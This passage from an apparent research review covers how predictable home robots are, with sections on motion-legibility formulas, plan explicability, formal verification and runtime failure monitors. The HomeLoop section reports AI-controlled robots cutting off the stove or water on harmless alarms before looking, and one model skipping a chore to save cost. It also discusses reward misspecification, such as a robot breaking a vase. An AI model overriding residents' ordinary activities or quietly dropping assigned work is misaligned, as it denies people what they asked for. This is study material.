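The five answers about HERB show the model's main weakness, which is that its formulas need a cost function that matches what the observer expects, and observers differ. Some don't expect efficient motion, at least from a machine whose joints they don't understand. If the function is wrong, a robot can score well on predictability and still surprise the people around it. Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge this and suggest that robots learn the cost function from people's demonstrations, or that people get used to the robot. In their early results, familiarisation helped with natural-looking motion but had severe limits otherwise.

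Pagliarani and colleagues replace the assumed cost with a statistical model of what people expect, which they write as $p_H$. Their measure of predictability is

$$\mathcal{M}_{\text{pred}}=\frac{1}{N}\log p_H\left(\xi^R_{0:N}\mid g^*,s\right)$$

where $\xi^R_{0:N}$ is the robot's completed path divided into $N$ steps, $g^*$ is its actual goal and $s$ is the context, such as the room and the task. This is the mean log-likelihood per step, and higher values mean that the motion agrees better with expectations. If people did expect efficiency in just the way Dragan and Srinivasa assume, the curved reach for the cup would score 1.5 lower than the direct one in total, or 0.15 lower per step over ten steps. The legibility measure is the same weighted average as before, with $p_H$ supplying the beliefs.

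Averaging over steps can hide one very unexpected movement. A 100-step reach that is slightly odd throughout, by 0.05 per step, gets the same score as one that is exactly as expected except for a single step about 150 times less likely than normal, which could be a lunge. Pagliarani and colleagues want evaluators to report rare and extreme behaviour separately, and this is a good reason to require it.

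To estimate $p_H$, they propose collecting demonstrations of how people would perform a task, or would want it performed, and fitting a probability distribution to them. Full demonstrations are expensive, and a person's arm may not move as the robot's does. So they add evidence from people who watch the robot work and step in when they dislike what it is doing:

$$\hat{p}_H^{\,\mathcal{D},I}(\xi\mid g^*,s)\;\propto\;\hat{p}_H^{\,\mathcal{D}}(\xi\mid g^*,s)\;\hat{q}_H^{\,I}(Z=0\mid \xi,g^*,s)$$

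The first factor on the right is the distribution fitted to the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$. The second, fitted to the record of interventions $I$, is the probability that nobody intervenes ($Z=0$) when the robot follows path $\xi$. Suppose two ways of handing over a cup are equally likely under the first factor, but people let the first go ahead 95% of the time and the second only 60%. The combined model then makes the first more likely than the second by a ratio of 95 to 60. If people also correct the robot's motion, their corrections are further examples of what they expect.

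Pagliarani and colleagues propose this method but report no experiment that tests it. They describe the estimates as proxies that researchers still have to check on new people and in new situations. The estimates may be poor proxies because people may demonstrate what they want from a robot rather than what they expect of it, and the HERB interviews suggest that the two can differ greatly. People may also stop a robot because it is slow or about to spill something, even if they expected the movement, and may not stop a movement that is surprising but harmless. The most convincing check would be to pause the robot partway through a movement and ask people what it will do next. That measures anticipation directly, and a household could repeat it after a month to see whether anyone had learned how the robot usually moves.

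### Smoothness as a stand-in

Since expectations are hard to measure, some researchers measure smoothness instead. Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, use a "predictability" indicator based on jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes:

$$\rho=\frac{J_{\max}-J}{J_{\max}-J_{\min}},\qquad J=\int_0^T j(t)^2\,dt$$

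Here $j(t)$ is the jerk of the robot's hand at time $t$, and $J$ adds up its square over the whole movement. $J_{\min}$ is the square of the lowest jerk the hand can produce, multiplied by the shortest duration of the movement, and $J_{\max}$ is the square of the highest jerk multiplied by the longest duration. An indicator value near 1 means smooth motion. Software can compute the indicator from the robot's motion data alone, and earlier research links low jerk to natural-looking arm movements that people find easier to anticipate.

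But the formula contains neither a goal nor an observer, so a hand that moves smoothly to the wrong cup scores as well as one that moves smoothly to the right cup. In the two-cup example, the direct reach has constant velocity and the curved reach has constant acceleration, so neither has any jerk once it is under way. The indicator gives both the same score, although under the model one is less than a quarter as predictable as the other. Campagna and colleagues also treat gentler curves as more legible, which would make the straight reach the more legible of the two, the opposite of Dragan's result.

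In an experiment by Campagna and colleagues, people did not consistently trust a robot arm more when it moved less jerkily. Fourteen participants each poured what they believed were hazardous chemicals with the arm 16 times, and repeatedly chose which of two movements they trusted more. The movements varied in duration (5 to 10 seconds), distance from the person's body (52 to 65 centimetres) and height. The researchers suggest that people may have preferred quick, direct movements to smooth ones that seemed slow.

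Measuring smoothness is probably more useful for flagging unpredictable movement than for scoring how predictable a robot is. People rarely expect jitter or abrupt replanning, whether the cause is an uncertain control policy or a safety filter that intervenes late.

### Hallways and doorways

A person who meets a wheeled robot in a hallway wants to know on which side it will pass. The person can usually see where the robot is headed, so its destination may be the wrong thing to convey. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, tested this with 45 people in a mock hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. Participants walked back and forth placing stickers at each end while a wheeled robot came towards them at 0.33 metres per second.

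The robot used five methods of steering. One made its destination clear, which in a straight hallway means heading for the far end. Although that motion is both predictable and legible by Dragan's formulas, participants changed speed most abruptly around it and gave it the lowest average rating for competence, 4.62 on a nine-point scale. Some complained that the robot took the same path as they did. Two methods that signalled a passing side and adapted it to the person's movements scored 5.75 and 5.66. A method that chose a side at random and kept to it also let people walk more smoothly than the destination method did, but they rated it no more competent than a robot that signalled nothing.

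People's answers about whether they could quickly tell where the robot was going did not differ significantly between methods. This is unsurprising because the hallway had only two ends, so everyone knew the robot's destination. How well the formulas work depends on the list of possible goals they are given, and the useful goals here were "left" and "right".

A distracted person learns less from any signal. Goyal and colleagues model this by dividing every cost in the belief formula by a number $\lambda$ that grows with inattention. With $\lambda=4$ in the two-cup example, the belief halfway along the curved reach falls from 88% to 62%, which is no higher than an attentive observer's belief when watching the direct reach. In a second study, again with 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted participants walk smoothly, though their ratings didn't consistently reflect this benefit.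 The robot was slow and the participants in the first study were mostly students in their early twenties, so neither study shows how legible motion would affect an 80-year-old with a walking frame.

Which side people pass on also depends on convention. *Unclogging Our Arteries* (2019), which studied gaze and lights as signals in a hallway, had its robot always move left because North Americans usually keep right. If people then got out of its way, the researchers could attribute this to the signal rather than to habit. A model that predicts motion from efficiency alone doesn't include such habits unless someone adds them to its objective function.

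A robot's distance and speed also affect how people expect it to move. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier hallway research in which robots that passed too close intruded on people's personal space, while those that made very wide detours looked inefficient. The simulated robots in *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026), a study of evacuation through a corridor, halve their speed within 5 metres of a person and stop within 1.5 metres. This rule is easy for people to learn, but in most homes somebody is nearly always within 5 metres, so the robot would seldom move at full speed.

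Many doorways are too narrow for a robot and a person to pass through together, so one has to wait. *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022) specifies that the robot should wait outside if the person reaches the door first. When their paths cross at right angles, the robot should slow to a stop and move on only when the person is out of sight. A visitor could learn these rules after one encounter.

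Avoiding collisions is a lower standard than moving predictably. In the simulations of *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024), a robot slows as the gap to a person shrinks. At a narrow doorway it keeps moving forward until just before a collision, then backs out until the way is clear. The test counts as a success because nobody gets hit. But the robot would appear to be going first, so someone walking towards the door would probably stop too, and both would wait.

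None of the robots in these experiments walked. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, note that people read a humanoid's gaze, posture and motion as signs of what it intends, and that a walking robot must constantly keep its balance over an area of support that changes with every step. A wheeled robot can usually stop where it is, but a humanoid in mid-stride may have to put its foot down first. If somebody bumps into it, it steps wherever balance requires, and a person in the hallway could easily mistake that step for a decision to come towards them.

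## Anticipating a robot's plans

People can tell from a robot's movements where it is going and still not understand its plan. Suppose a resident on the sofa asks for a cup, and the robot heads for the dining room instead of the hallway to the kitchen. She can't tell why, though the robot may be following the best plan available.

### Why a good plan can look wrong

The robot often has information that the resident lacks. For example, its sensors may have detected that a draught blew the hallway door shut, making the route through the dining room quicker.

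The robot's model of the home, or of its own abilities, can also differ from the resident's. In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015), a robot built towers from blocks that looked alike to people, although some were heavy and took more effort to lift. The plan that required the least effort sometimes involved extra moves with the light blocks, which seemed pointless to anyone who didn't know about the weights.

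Finally, the robot's objective may omit something that people take for granted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known example, an imaginary cleaning robot. If its designers reward it only for cleaning, it may knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Zhang and colleagues describe a robot that has to darken a room. It can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs, and breaking the bulbs may be easiest if it has trouble moving around.

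A robot's plan may confuse a resident because she doesn't know about a door or that some blocks are heavy. Telling her is enough to end that confusion. But if the robot has smashed a vase, she is right to be surprised, and its designers have to change the robot's objective.

### Explicability and plan predictability

Zhang, Kambhampati and colleagues call a plan explicable when it fits what a person expects of the robot. They measure this by having an observer who knows the robot's goal watch its actions one at a time and name the task each seems to serve, such as collecting or storing something. Explicability is the share of actions that the observer can connect to a task. If a robot drives to an empty corner and straight back, the observer probably can't connect the return trip to any task.

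One way to measure a plan's predictability is the share of actions at which an observer correctly names the task she expects next. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) instead defines a plan as more predictable when fewer ways of finishing it seem possible to someone who knows the goal and has seen the first steps. A plan can be explicable, meaning that it makes sense to the observer, without being predictable. If two routes to the kitchen are equally good, either makes sense, but the resident can't tell which one the robot will take until it turns.

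A robot can weigh the cost of a plan against how odd it will look. Zhang and colleagues have it choose the plan

$$\pi^*=\arg\min_{\pi}\left[\text{cost}(\pi)+\alpha\,\text{dist}(\pi,\pi_H)\right]$$

where $\text{cost}(\pi)$ is what plan $\pi$ costs the robot, $\pi_H$ is the plan the person expects, and $\text{dist}$ measures how much the two differ. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much her expectations matter. At zero, the robot ignores them.

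For the cup, suppose the hallway route takes the robot 20 seconds if the door is open and 60 if it is shut, while the dining-room route takes 35. The resident can't see the door from the sofa and thinks it is open, so she expects the robot to take the hallway. Let the distance be the time she would think a route wastes. This is 15 seconds for the dining-room route and zero for the hallway route.

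| | Hallway, opening the door | Dining room |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the robot | 60 | 35 |
| Distance from the expected plan | 0 | 15 |
| Total with $\alpha=1$ | 60 | 50 |
| Total with $\alpha=2$ | 60 | 65 |

The robot takes the detour if $\alpha$ is below 25/15, or about 1.7. In this example, $\alpha$ is the number of seconds the robot will spend to spare her one second of apparently wasted travel. (The hallway route may puzzle her too, since the robot takes 40 seconds longer than it should, but a distance based only on the route ignores this.)

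The result depends on how the designer measures distance, and *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI* (2021) reports no consensus on that. If the distance were the number of rooms she didn't expect the robot to enter, it would be 1 for the detour, and the threshold for $\alpha$ would rise to 25. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) proposes learning the distance by combining three measures of the difference between plans and fitting the combination to scores that people give. Zhang and colleagues instead train a statistical model on plans that people have labelled, to estimate how they would label a new one.

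The researchers tested their method by showing 13 people videos of the robot building eight towers, using both the most efficient plan and a more explicable plan for each. Participants could connect 78% of the actions to the task in the most efficient plans and 97% in the explicable plans, and they rated the plans' comprehensibility at 6.92 and 9.65 out of 10, respectively. The researchers chose towers for which the most efficient plan was likely to look odd, so the difference would probably be smaller in everyday chores. The experiment also provides little evidence about predictability, because building the tower was the only task and participants had no next task to guess. In a separate simulation, plans chosen for predictability took about 6.5% more steps on average, which most households would probably accept.

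### Changing the plan or explaining it

The robot could also take the detour and tell the resident that the hallway door is shut. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combine the two options by having the robot choose a plan $\pi$ and a set of facts $\mathcal{E}$ to tell the person, so as to minimize

$$|\mathcal{E}|+\alpha\,\left|C(\pi)-C^*\right|$$

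Here $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of facts the robot tells the person, $C(\pi)$ is the plan's cost to the robot, and $C^*$ is the cost of the robot's best plan. The chosen plan must be the best one from the person's point of view once she has heard the facts. A higher $\alpha$ makes the robot explain more and compromise less in this formula, but compromise more in Zhang's.

Opening the hallway door requires no explanation but wastes 25 seconds, for a total of $25\alpha$. The detour wastes no time but requires explaining one fact, for a total of 1. The robot should therefore take the detour and explain it whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.04, that is, when hearing one fact burdens her less than losing 25 seconds. For a shut door, a short explanation is almost always better than the delay.

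Explaining a plan can take longer when the person's knowledge of the building is badly out of date. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a robot in a collapsed building whose human commander has an old map. The robot can either clear rubble from a passage and report one change to the map, or use a newly opened gap and report three changes.

In another experiment, 27 people judged whether a robot's route was the best possible. They could ask for an explanation but lost a few points for doing so. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and took 2.5 facts to explain. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and took one fact, while fully explicable plans had a cost of 16 and took none. People asked for explanations less often when the plan was explicable, but still did so about a third of the time, partly because the game penalized wrong answers. They asked about as often for compromise plans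 as for the robot's best plans, since both looked wrong on their maps. There were only 25 cases with compromise plans, but the result makes sense, because if a robot has to explain itself anyway, making its route slightly less strange helps little unless it also shortens the explanation.

Changing the plan to match what people expect is better when nobody can hear or understand an explanation, for instance because the resident is asleep or a two-year-old is in the way. It may also be better for small, frequent deviations, since few people want a robot to explain its route all day. Explaining is better when the expected plan would be dangerous, for instance if it meant carrying hot soup past a play mat.

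Both methods require the robot to know what people believe, and Chakraborti and colleagues assume that it does. This is harder in a household because its members believe different things. If a daughter shut the hallway door, she expects the robot to take a detour, but her father, who doesn't know the door is shut, doesn't. A plan that matches his expectations will look odd to her, but the robot can tell them both about the door without doing any harm.

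Neither method fixes an objective that leaves something out. If a robot explains that it broke the bulbs because this was quicker, people can understand its plan, but the plan is still unacceptable. A large penalty for unexpected plans could prevent some of these cases, since people don't expect robots to smash bulbs. But the penalty works only if the robot's model of what people expect covers the case, and designers who left the vase out of the objective may also leave it out of this model.

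### Replanning and recovery

A robot may not detect that a door is shut until it gets there. It then has to turn round and cross the living room again, which looks like indecision to someone watching. Robots also get stuck for other reasons, and the software that frees them can make them behave strangely.

A robot had unexpected navigation problems during an experiment in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, a suburban house full of sensors where researchers test robots. Thirty-eight people each helped a wheeled robot called Fetch clear away cups so that the researchers could compare two ways of speeding up and slowing down. The pilot had shown no navigation failures. But on 26 of the experiment's 760 short trips, the robot paused for longer than usual while it calculated a path, moving its head up and down to aim its camera. On another 33, it found no path within 25 seconds, and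 its software made it rotate to free itself.

The researchers then asked participants how they thought the robot had handled the task. Fifteen comments described it as checking or recognizing something, 13 as hesitating or waiting, and nine as deciding or being confused. One participant thought it was asking for a cup. The comments show that people readily see a purpose in movements that have none, and disagree about what that purpose is. But the counts include comments on trips that went smoothly, and there was no planned comparison, so they can't show how much the failures made the robot harder to anticipate.

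The robot had a problem on only about 8% of trips, but each participant watched 20 trips, and 31 of the 38 saw at least one problem. A household that uses a robot every day would therefore see its recovery routine often, so designers should treat the routine as part of the robot's normal behaviour. For example, the robot could announce that it has lost its way and is about to turn on the spot, although the experiment didn't test whether this would help.

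### Proving what a robot will do

When a robot follows written rules, researchers can sometimes prove what it will do. Care-O-bot, a wheeled robot with an arm and a tray, also worked in Robot House, where 31 default rules governed its high-level decisions. Under one rule, if the fridge door had been open for more than 30 seconds and the robot had not yet alerted anyone, it would drive to the living room and announce, "The fridge door is open!"

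Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015), in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, examined these rules by model checking. This means describing a system in a simplified form and having a program go through every possible run of that description, looking for one that violates a stated property. Theirs contained the robot and its rules, the house and its sensors, a clock and one resident. Each hour from noon to 9 p.m., the resident could watch television, go to the kitchen or living room, send the robot to either, or do nothing. The researchers checked four properties:

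- If the resident sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually goes there.
- If the resident sends the robot to the sofa, it eventually goes there.
- If someone has been on the sofa for an hour with the television on, and the robot has not yet asked about watching television, it eventually comes over and asks.
- At 5 p.m., the robot eventually registers that medicine is due.

In temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic, the first of these is

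$$\Box\,(\text{sent to kitchen}\Rightarrow\Diamond\,\text{in kitchen})$$

where $\Box$ means "always" and $\Diamond$ means "now or at some later time".

All four properties held. Webster and colleagues then tested three more realistic versions of the resident, using a log of someone who had lived in the house for about four and a half days. One version replayed the first 21 hours of the log, another let the resident choose among 26 activities, and the last allowed 133 combinations of activities, such as having a meal while taking medicine. The properties held in all three, even though the last version had more than four million states to check.

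These properties guarantee less than they seem to. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a robot that reaches the kitchen three hours late still satisfies the first property. The property about medicine covers only what the robot's software records, so it does not guarantee that the resident hears a reminder or takes the pills.

In *The fridge door is open*, Dixon, Webster and colleagues used a less restrictive model of the house than their first model, letting the doorbell ring, the fridge open or the television come on at any moment. They also included the robot's priorities, which let urgent behaviours interrupt less urgent ones. Only three of the seven properties they checked held, and they could not prove any of the properties they had proved with the first model. For example, the robot might never reach the kitchen after the resident sent it there, because answering the door takes priority.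 But it would always finish its fridge announcement once it had started, because nothing could interrupt that.

The fridge rule also cancels pending orders to go to the table, the sofa or the charger. If a resident sends the robot to the table and leaves the fridge open, the robot may report the open fridge and never go to the table. Few people would predict this, even though the robot is following its rules.

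Both results are correct for the researchers' models, but they don't cover what those models leave out. Webster and colleagues assumed perfect sensors and a single occupant. In both models, the robot can also drive to a room without meeting obstacles such as a bunched-up rug or a chair in the doorway. The failed proofs may be more useful to a household than the successful ones, because a model checker can produce an example of how a property fails. A manufacturer could use that example to warn owners that the robot may abandon an errand when the doorbell rings.

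Proofs are harder to obtain for robots that handle objects. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) survey research on long manipulation tasks and find that formal support is weak when the robot has a lot of physical contact with objects. If a language model makes the plans, there is no list of rules to check, so researchers mostly have to test what the model does.

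### Language models as planners

*HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) describes the most relevant test for homes, a simulation in which a language model that can interpret images controls a wheeled, two-armed robot and household devices such as the stove, door lock and water main. The model can also look through cameras and message residents or the emergency services.

The benchmark has 20 tasks: seven hazards, six requests, three events at the door, two possible medical emergencies and two chores. The same alert can have several causes. A smoke alarm may be triggered by an overheating pan, a pan that is already on fire, a resident frying food or a faulty sensor. The model has to switch off the stove and call the emergency services if there is a fire, but leave the stove on if a resident is frying food.

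ElMallah and colleagues ran each of six models twice on every task. The overall score gives the five groups of tasks equal weight.

| Model | Overall score | Runs passed, of 40 | Failed runs with a forbidden intervention | Failed runs with a missed intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.9% | 24 | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 51.4% | 22 | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.2% | 22 | 5 | 1 |
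| Gemma 4 31B | 42.9% | 21 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39.0% | 18 | 11 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.0% | 11 | 12 | 2 |

Astra leads largely because it was the only model that managed to empty the dryer. None of the models locked up the house after the resident left.

In 42 of the 122 failed runs, the robot did something the task prohibited, such as shutting off the water because of a spill, and in 16 it failed to intervene when it should have. Astra and Luna cut off the stove or the water in all 14 of their runs that began with a smoke or leak alarm, although eight of those alarms were benign or faulty. They usually did so within a second, before looking through any camera. In the cooking task, Astra identified the person at the stove about 15 seconds after switching the stove off.

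This behaviour is highly predictable, and a family would soon learn that they lose the use of the stove when they fry onions. It is also largely unnecessary. In the simulation, an overheating pan catches fire 170 seconds after the alarm, and the models that looked first typically acted within 25 seconds of simulated time. Qwen, the slowest of them, typically took just under two minutes once the time it needed to generate its replies is included. That is soon enough to prevent a pan fire, though in one run the delay would have let a leak exceed the allowed 60 litres.

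The benchmark's scoring gives equal weight to an interrupted meal and a missed emergency, which most people would not, so the ratio of 42 to 16 doesn't mean that overreacting is the greater danger. Gemma made no forbidden interventions in these runs, but across all its tests in the main house it made only one of 20 required emergency calls.

HomeLoop also contains a small example of how an objective can mislead a planner. When the researchers showed Astra what each action cost, it passed 10 tasks instead of 12. It left the laundry in the dryer and notified the resident, calling this "the best inexpensive option".

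The simulation is easier for the robot than a real home in some ways. Objects don't slip from the robot's hands, the software that identifies them uses the simulator's own data, and the simulation pauses while the model generates a reply. Most of the runs took place in one house, and the two runs of each task were nearly identical. No residents took part, so the study can't show whether people could have anticipated any of the robot's decisions.

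ElMallah and colleagues tested Gemma in ten more homes, using only tasks that a scripted program with full information could complete. It passed 42% of them, below the 60% implied by its results in the original house. In that house it had left the cook alone both times, so people who had watched it there would have had good reason to expect it to do the same elsewhere. But it switched off the stove during cooking in seven of the eight other homes where the researchers tried this task.

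## Learned policies and warnings of failure

A robot's policy turns each step of its plan into movement, and a learned policy may move the robot differently each time. Researchers have therefore measured how small changes in a room affect such policies. They have also built runtime monitors, programs that track a robot as it works and warn when failure looks likely.

### From images to a burst of movement

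A vision-language-action model takes in the latest camera images, the instruction and usually the robot's joint positions, and produces a list of commands for the next few moments, called an action chunk. The robot carries out the first part of the list, takes new images and runs the model again. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations with eight commands per chunk at 20 commands a second, so each chunk lasted 0.4 seconds. If someone steps forward just after the robot has taken its images, the robot's commands may not change until the next chunk.

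Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, writes the process as

$$(a_{t|t},\,a_{t+1|t},\,\dots,\,a_{t+h-1|t})\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$, $h$ is the number of commands, and $a_{t+1|t}$ is the command for time $t+1$ as predicted at time $t$. The symbol $\sim$ means that the policy draws the list at random from a distribution it has learned.

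Many current models, including π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, draw the list by a method called flow matching. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, give the formula:

$$a=a_0+\int_0^1 v_\tau(o,a_\tau)\,d\tau,\qquad a_0\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

The model starts from random numbers $a_0$ and adjusts them little by little until they form a plausible movement $a$. The adjustment $v_\tau$ depends on the images, joint positions and instruction (together written $o$) and on the half-finished movement $a_\tau$, where $\tau$ measures progress through the calculation, not time in the room. Other models, such as OpenVLA, produce commands one piece at a time, as a chatbot produces words.

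The randomness is useful because people demonstrate the same task in different ways. They sometimes pick up a mug by the handle and sometimes by the rim, and a policy that learned the average of the two might close its fingers on the air in between. Sampling lets the policy pick one grasp, but a person watching can't tell in advance which it will be. This matters much more when she is holding the mug out to the robot than when the mug is on the counter.

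Developers could start from the same random numbers every time, an option that Seligmann and colleagues mention for robots that don't need several ways of acting. Identical inputs would then produce identical movements. But no two images of a kitchen are identical, and a slightly different shadow could still make the robot reach for the rim instead of the handle.

### Small changes in the room

Agia reports that current vision-language-action models are highly sensitive to lighting, the wording of the instruction, and the shape, position and appearance of an object, and even to irrelevant features of the scene. Designers may be unable to foresee the resulting failures.

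In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) tested SmolVLA, a small model from 2025. In one set of tests, the model attempted ten tasks in a simulated kitchen while the researchers changed the scene.

| Change to the scene | Attempts that failed |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Walls painted blue | 15% |
| Light dimmed to a quarter | 27% |
| Darker objects | 30% |
| Camera moved 5 cm and turned 5° | 37% |
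| Gripper fingers worn almost smooth | 38% |
| Dim light and darker objects together | 53% |

The researchers chose the strength of each harmful change to bring the failure rate as close as possible to 40%, so the table doesn't show how much a typical change matters. It does show that a small change can make a robot fail more often, such as a five-centimetre shift in its camera, which a child could cause by bumping into it. The combined effect of two changes can also be larger than the sum of their separate effects. Dim light added 15 percentage points to the failure rate and darker objects added 18, but the two together added 41.

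The LIBERO-Plus benchmark alters a standard set of simulated tasks in seven ways. On one group of these tasks, SmolVLA failed 17% of the time without any alterations. Jadhav and colleagues found that it failed about as often with new backgrounds (17%) or altered lighting (14%), but more often when objects were in different places (34%) or the camera's viewpoint changed (55%). It failed 81% of the time when the instruction was reworded. Few residents would expect rewording a request to cause more failures than changing the background.

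Larger models probably cope better, but they also have trouble with wording. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) told the model π0 *not* to do simulated tasks at which it normally succeeded more than 90% of the time. It still did them in roughly half of its attempts. That failure rate would be far too high in a home, where a parent might tell a robot not to pick up a knife.

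Success rates on real robots also leave the outcome of any one attempt uncertain. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0.5 succeeded in 61% of attempts with cubes and 64% of attempts at kitchen tasks. An off-the-shelf version of π0 failed every preliminary attempt on Rajaprakash and colleagues' own robot arm, so they trained it further on 20 demonstrations.

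Physical Intelligence reported in November 2025 that a newer model, π\*0.6, had folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. According to Jadhav and colleagues, π\*0.6 improves by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score) on data from its own deployments. Encouragingly, the run shows that a learned policy can keep working in a place it wasn't trained in. But it is weak evidence about how often such a policy fails, because a robot that needs help every three hours on average would still have about a 50% chance of getting through two hours without any. The task is also low-risk, since a mistake usually results only in a badly folded shirt.

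### Errors that build up

Small chances of failure add up over a long chore. As in the example of fetching a cup, a robot with an independent 99% chance of success at each of 20 steps completes all of them only about 82% of the time ($0.99^{20}\approx 0.82$). To finish the task 90% of the time, it would need about a 99.5% chance of success at each step. With a 99% chance at each step, a 69-step chore is about as likely to fail as to succeed.

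Assuming that steps succeed or fail independently often overestimates the chance of finishing a task. Suppose the robot grasps a cup slightly off-centre at the fifth step. This causes no immediate failure, but the cup is now held at an angle that was rare in training, so every later step is harder. If each of the remaining 15 steps now has a 95% chance of success, the chance of finishing falls from 86% to 46%. Kim and colleagues describe such errors as dormant until a later contact with an object exposes them, so the robot can look competent at every step while the risk grows. Agia adds that even reliable short skills can fail in sequence, because one skill may leave things in a state that the next can't handle.

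A robot can still complete a task after an error if it notices the error in time. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failed steps in time for the robot to retry once, with the same 99% chance of success. The chance that a step fails for good drops from 1% to about 0.11%, and the chance of completing a 20-step task rises from 82% to about 98%. This only works for mistakes the robot can undo, so it helps when the robot fails to grasp a cup but not when it drops one while carrying it.

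### Checking whether predictions agree

STAC, a monitor that Agia developed, checks for signs that a policy keeps changing course by comparing successive chunks of predicted commands where they overlap. If the robot predicts 16 commands and carries out eight before running the model again, two successive predictions cover the same eight moments. When the policy is working well, the predictions for those moments should roughly agree.

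The monitor can't simply compare one predicted movement with the next, because a policy that could equally well take the handle or the rim may draw one and then the other without anything being wrong. STAC therefore does the following:

1. At each run of the model, it draws many possible chunks instead of one.
2. It compares the new collection with the previous one over the moments they share, and calculates a statistical distance between them.
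3. It adds up these distances from the start of the task.
4. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

If half the sampled movements go for the handle and half for the rim both times, the distance is close to zero. If 90% go for the handle at first and 90% go for the rim a moment later, it is large. In symbols, the running total is

$$\eta_t=\sum_{i=0}^{j-1}\hat{D}\left(\bar{\pi}_{ik},\tilde{\pi}_{(i+1)k}\right)$$

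where $k$ is the number of commands the robot executes per chunk, $t=jk$ is the current time, $\hat{D}$ is the distance, and $\bar{\pi}$ and $\tilde{\pi}$ are the earlier and later predictions for the shared moments. Adding up the distances lets the monitor catch slight but persistent jitter, as well as a single large change of course.

Agia tested STAC on a real robot pushing a chair under a table. STAC caught eight of ten failures, on average 9.8 seconds into the attempt, and raised one false alarm in ten successful attempts. In a simulation in which two robots closed boxes of unfamiliar sizes, it caught 99% of failures and let 93% of successful attempts continue. Three monitors that only checked whether the scene looked unfamiliar raised a false alarm on every successful attempt in that simulation. Unfamiliarity is therefore a poor sign of failure, and a home robot that stopped whenever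 it saw something new would often stop needlessly.

STAC is much worse at detecting a policy that is consistently wrong. When robots mostly failed by stalling or drifting away from the task, it caught only 44% of failures. Agia paired it with a general vision-language model, GPT-4o or Claude, which assessed from video whether the robot was making progress. Together they caught 93%. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable when a robot is standing still in front of a cupboard but far too slow when it is swinging a pan.

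These 2024 experiments used diffusion policies, which also sample their movements but control a robot for one particular task. Seligmann and colleagues later tested STAC on two vision-language-action models and found that its usefulness depended heavily on the model. On LIBERO-Plus, it separated failures from successes almost perfectly for X-VLA, scoring 1.00 out of 1, but scored only 0.45 for π0.5. They also built a check that needs less computation because it compares the chunk the robot would use anyway with the previous one, without drawing extra samples. It scored 0.96 for X-VLA and 0.75 for π0.5. Together with a test for unusual internal activity, it added one to three milliseconds to each run of the model.

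Neither version can catch a policy that confidently does the wrong thing. Seligmann and colleagues say their monitor can miss failures such as confidently stopping or ignoring an instruction. For example, a robot might trigger no alarm when it smoothly picks up a knife it was told to leave alone.

### Reading risk from inside the model

As a neural network turns images into commands, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called its hidden state. These numbers may show signs of failure before the robot's movements do. SAFE, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2025, looks for these signs with a much smaller network called a probe.

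To build the probe, researchers record the hidden states while the robot attempts many tasks, and label each attempt as a success or a failure. They then train the probe to turn the hidden state at each moment into a risk score, without changing the policy. When the robot is at work, the monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold, which can vary during the task.

SAFE is trained on crude labels that cover whole attempts. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, the entire attempt counts as a failure, including the good grasp. To address this, Park and colleagues train their probe, Hide-and-Seek, to give the most suspicious moment of a failed attempt a higher score than the most suspicious moment of a successful one. The probe can then learn which moments indicate failure without anyone marking them.

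Park and colleagues compared the three monitors on tasks the probes had not been trained on. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing scores 50%.

| Monitor | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, simulated | π0.5, simulated | π0.5, real kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 62% | 49% | 59% | not tested |
| SAFE | 78% | 80% | 64% | 88% |
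| Hide-and-Seek | 83% | 89% | 71% | 97% |

The 97% is impressive, but the new tasks used the same robot and setting as the old ones. The researchers also set the monitors to allow false alarms on 15% to 25% of successful attempts, more than most households would tolerate.

Unlike STAC, probes need examples of failure. Collecting these in a laboratory takes some time and breaks a few objects, but doing so in a home requires letting the robot fail there.

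### How early the warnings come

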